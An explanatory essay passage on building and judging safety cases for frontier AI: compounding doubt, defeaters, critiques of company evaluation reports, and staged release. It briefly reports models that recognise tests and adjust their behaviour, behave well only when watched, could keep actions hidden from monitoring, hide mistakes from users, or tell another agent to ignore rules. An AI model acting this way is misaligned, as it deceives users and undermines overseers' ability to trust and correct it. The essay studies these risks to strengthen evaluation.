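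Another step in the example relies on a weak inference, which can be easy to miss in a well-organized argument. The inference is that an attack using AI will not cause more than a billion dollars of damage in the week after its detection, because no new type of attack ever has. Barrett and colleagues don't present this as a strong argument, but writing it out helps a reviewer see the objection that attacks by people may be a poor guide to what AI makes possible.

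### How doubt accumulates

When every claim in an argument has to be true, small doubts add up quickly. If there are ten independent claims and each has a probability of 95%, the probability that they are all true is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

To be 95% confident in all ten, a developer would have to be about 99.5% confident in each. Barrett and colleagues found much the same in a seven-component fragment of their hacking argument, where 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each component. They doubt that anyone could justify such figures for claims about uncertain future events, and a complete safety case would have many more components.

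The result depends on the claims being independent. Without that assumption, the probability that all ten are true could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 95% if the claims are always either all true or all false, and 50% if no two are ever false at the same time. A careful developer could therefore add up the ten 5% chances of error and report a confidence of at least 50%.

The 60% is the probability that every claim in this argument is true, not the probability that the system is safe. The system might be safe even if one of the claims is false. For example, the rehearsed shutdown might take nine days instead of seven, but an attack that makes a shutdown necessary might never happen.

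A second argument that does not share the first one's assumptions can make up for much of the lost confidence. If two independent arguments each have a 60% chance of being sound, there is a 16% chance that neither is, so the developer can be at least 84% confident in the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues suggest investigating arguments of this form. But the arguments have to be independent, and an inability test and a test of good behaviour may not be, because both fail if the model recognised the tests and adjusted its behaviour.

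A developer can also make a weaker claim. It will be more confident that the chance of hacking damage above a stated amount is below a stated figure than that the system poses no hacking risk at all. As with Dellsén's rule, the narrower conclusion is less informative but more likely to be true.

Many safety engineers distrust these numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative opinion of numerical confidence and only one had a positive opinion. Even the inventors of Assurance 2.0 think the final figure means little by itself and should be used only to compare arguments or find their weakest parts.

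The main difficulty is deciding where to get the starting probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tried replacing a panel of human experts with language models that play the experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but they can still be wrong, and models trained on similar data could all make the same mistake. Barrett and colleagues also think that trying to estimate confidence can improve a safety case even if the number isn't credible, because it makes people look closely at each step.

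### Counting the doubts removed

Eliminative argumentation expresses confidence without using probabilities. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed it at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They borrowed the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's idea that confidence in a claim grows as we eliminate reasons to doubt it. Reviewers list these reasons, called defeaters, and the developer tries to eliminate them. If the developer eliminates eight of ten, the reviewers write the confidence in the claim as 8|10.

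This notation is best read as a record of unfinished work, not as a probability of 80%. The two remaining doubts could be trivial, or either one could make the system unacceptable, so the list of doubts is more informative than the count.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) used defeaters similarly in a report on autonomous systems that use machine learning, written for the British defence ministry's research laboratory. They held workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters, and they added claims and evidence to the argument in response. They also suggest building a counter-case, an argument that the system is *not* safe. Someone who has to make the strongest case against a system may notice problems that a reviewer checking the developer's argument line by line would miss.

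This method cannot count doubts that nobody has raised. A developer that thinks of two doubts and removes both scores 2|2, while a more thorough one that removes 28 out of 30 still has two left. By score alone, the less thorough developer has done better. Bloomfield and colleagues include the possibility that the case is incomplete among their examples of doubts, but no particular piece of evidence can remove that doubt, for the same reason that no test can target an alternative nobody has thought of.

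Comparing the doubts found by two separate teams of reviewers could give a rough estimate of how many both teams missed. Suppose one team finds 20 serious doubts, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second team found half of the first team's doubts, so its 15 may be half of all the doubts, which would make 30 in total. Together the teams found 25, so about five would remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low if the teams think alike, because they will find the same doubts and miss the same ones. Barrett and colleagues recommend including reviewers from outside the company, which should reduce this problem but cannot remove it.

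Someone also has to decide when a doubt has been removed. In October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI might reasonably count those doubts as removed, but an outside reader should keep them on the list until someone other than OpenAI has checked the fixes.

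### Do company reports support their conclusions?

Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) criticised the reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were publishing. His main complaint was that the companies gave test results and then said a model was not too dangerous, without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

OpenAI's model o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biological tests, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI said the test was becoming too easy. OpenAI still placed o3 below the level at which it could meaningfully help beginners make known biological weapons, and did not say what result would have changed its mind. DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic stressed that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude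 Opus 4, which it had not been able to clear, but a less capable model could still be dangerous.

He also found signs of poor elicitation. On one set of research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from a version of Claude that had scored 0.51 when METR tested it, although Anthropic said the two scores were not directly comparable. DeepMind's score on another test rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when it allowed the model several attempts.

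One reader replied that high thresholds for danger can be reasonable. Tests leave out much of what makes real work difficult, such as remembering what happened over a long project, so a model can beat experts on a test and still be of little use to a criminal. This might well have been true of o3, but Stein-Perlman's complaint was that the companies had not given any such argument about what the scores mean.

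Practice has changed since then. OpenAI's September 2026 paper on safety cases for training described them as a goal. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced them and was requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment during research, so at that stage it depends heavily on restricting what the model can reach. This is sensible while the explanation of the model's good behaviour is open, as long as the restrictions work.

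A safety case answers Stein-Perlman's criticism only if outsiders can read it and it specifies which results would have changed the decision. If a company keeps its safety case private, it is still asking readers to trust the conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz made much the same criticism as Stein-Perlman about the biological tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026.

OpenAI has also begun to publish regular reports of unexpected behaviour by its models. The first six include cases of models hiding mistakes from users and one of a model leaving instructions for another agent to ignore OpenAI's rules. According to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026), OpenAI warns that these are individual cases and do not show how common such behaviour is. The reports are a good source of defeaters for a safety case because each describes something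 a model has done, but they cannot support a claim that such behaviour is rare.

### Releasing a system in stages

A developer that cannot settle on an explanation can start with the use for which its safety conclusion is most robust. It might let 200 employees use a model for ordinary work, with few permissions and close monitoring, before offering it to anyone else. To do this, the developer has to accept that the model is safe enough for those employees, but need not believe that it is safe in general.

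The acceptance should also have an end date, since a trial without one can turn into a full release just because nobody stopped it. Clymer and colleagues define a safety case for a limited period of use, after which evaluators must reassess the system, much as regulators renew certificates in other industries.

Limited use produces evidence that tests cannot, because the tasks, files and mistakes are real. OpenAI saw its experience with the long-running model as further support for releasing systems gradually. A trial without failures can also limit how high the failure rate is likely to be. If the 200 employees give the model 30,000 tasks in a month and nothing goes wrong, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate in that kind of use, provided that the tasks are independent and the monitoring would have detected a failure.

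A trial usually reveals a failure by letting it happen. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in 100,000 tasks. A first stage of 10,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of revealing this. A second stage of a million tasks will almost certainly reveal it, but should also produce about ten harmful incidents. This may be an acceptable way to learn about mistakes that people can reverse, but not about catastrophes, so the developer needs other evidence before any stage in which a catastrophe becomes possible.

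The results of one stage also may not apply to the next. Employees rarely try to misuse their company's model, so a million harmless tasks run by employees would show little about what criminals could do with it. A model that behaves well only when watched might behave well throughout a closely monitored trial. If the developer retrains the model or gives it more permissions between stages, the next stage tests a different system or a different use.

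The value of a trial also depends on what would have made the developer stop it. If the developer decides beforehand that certain incidents will end the trial, and looks for them, then reaching the next stage is evidence that they did not occur. Outsiders learn nothing from the developer's decision to continue if it planned to do so whatever happened.
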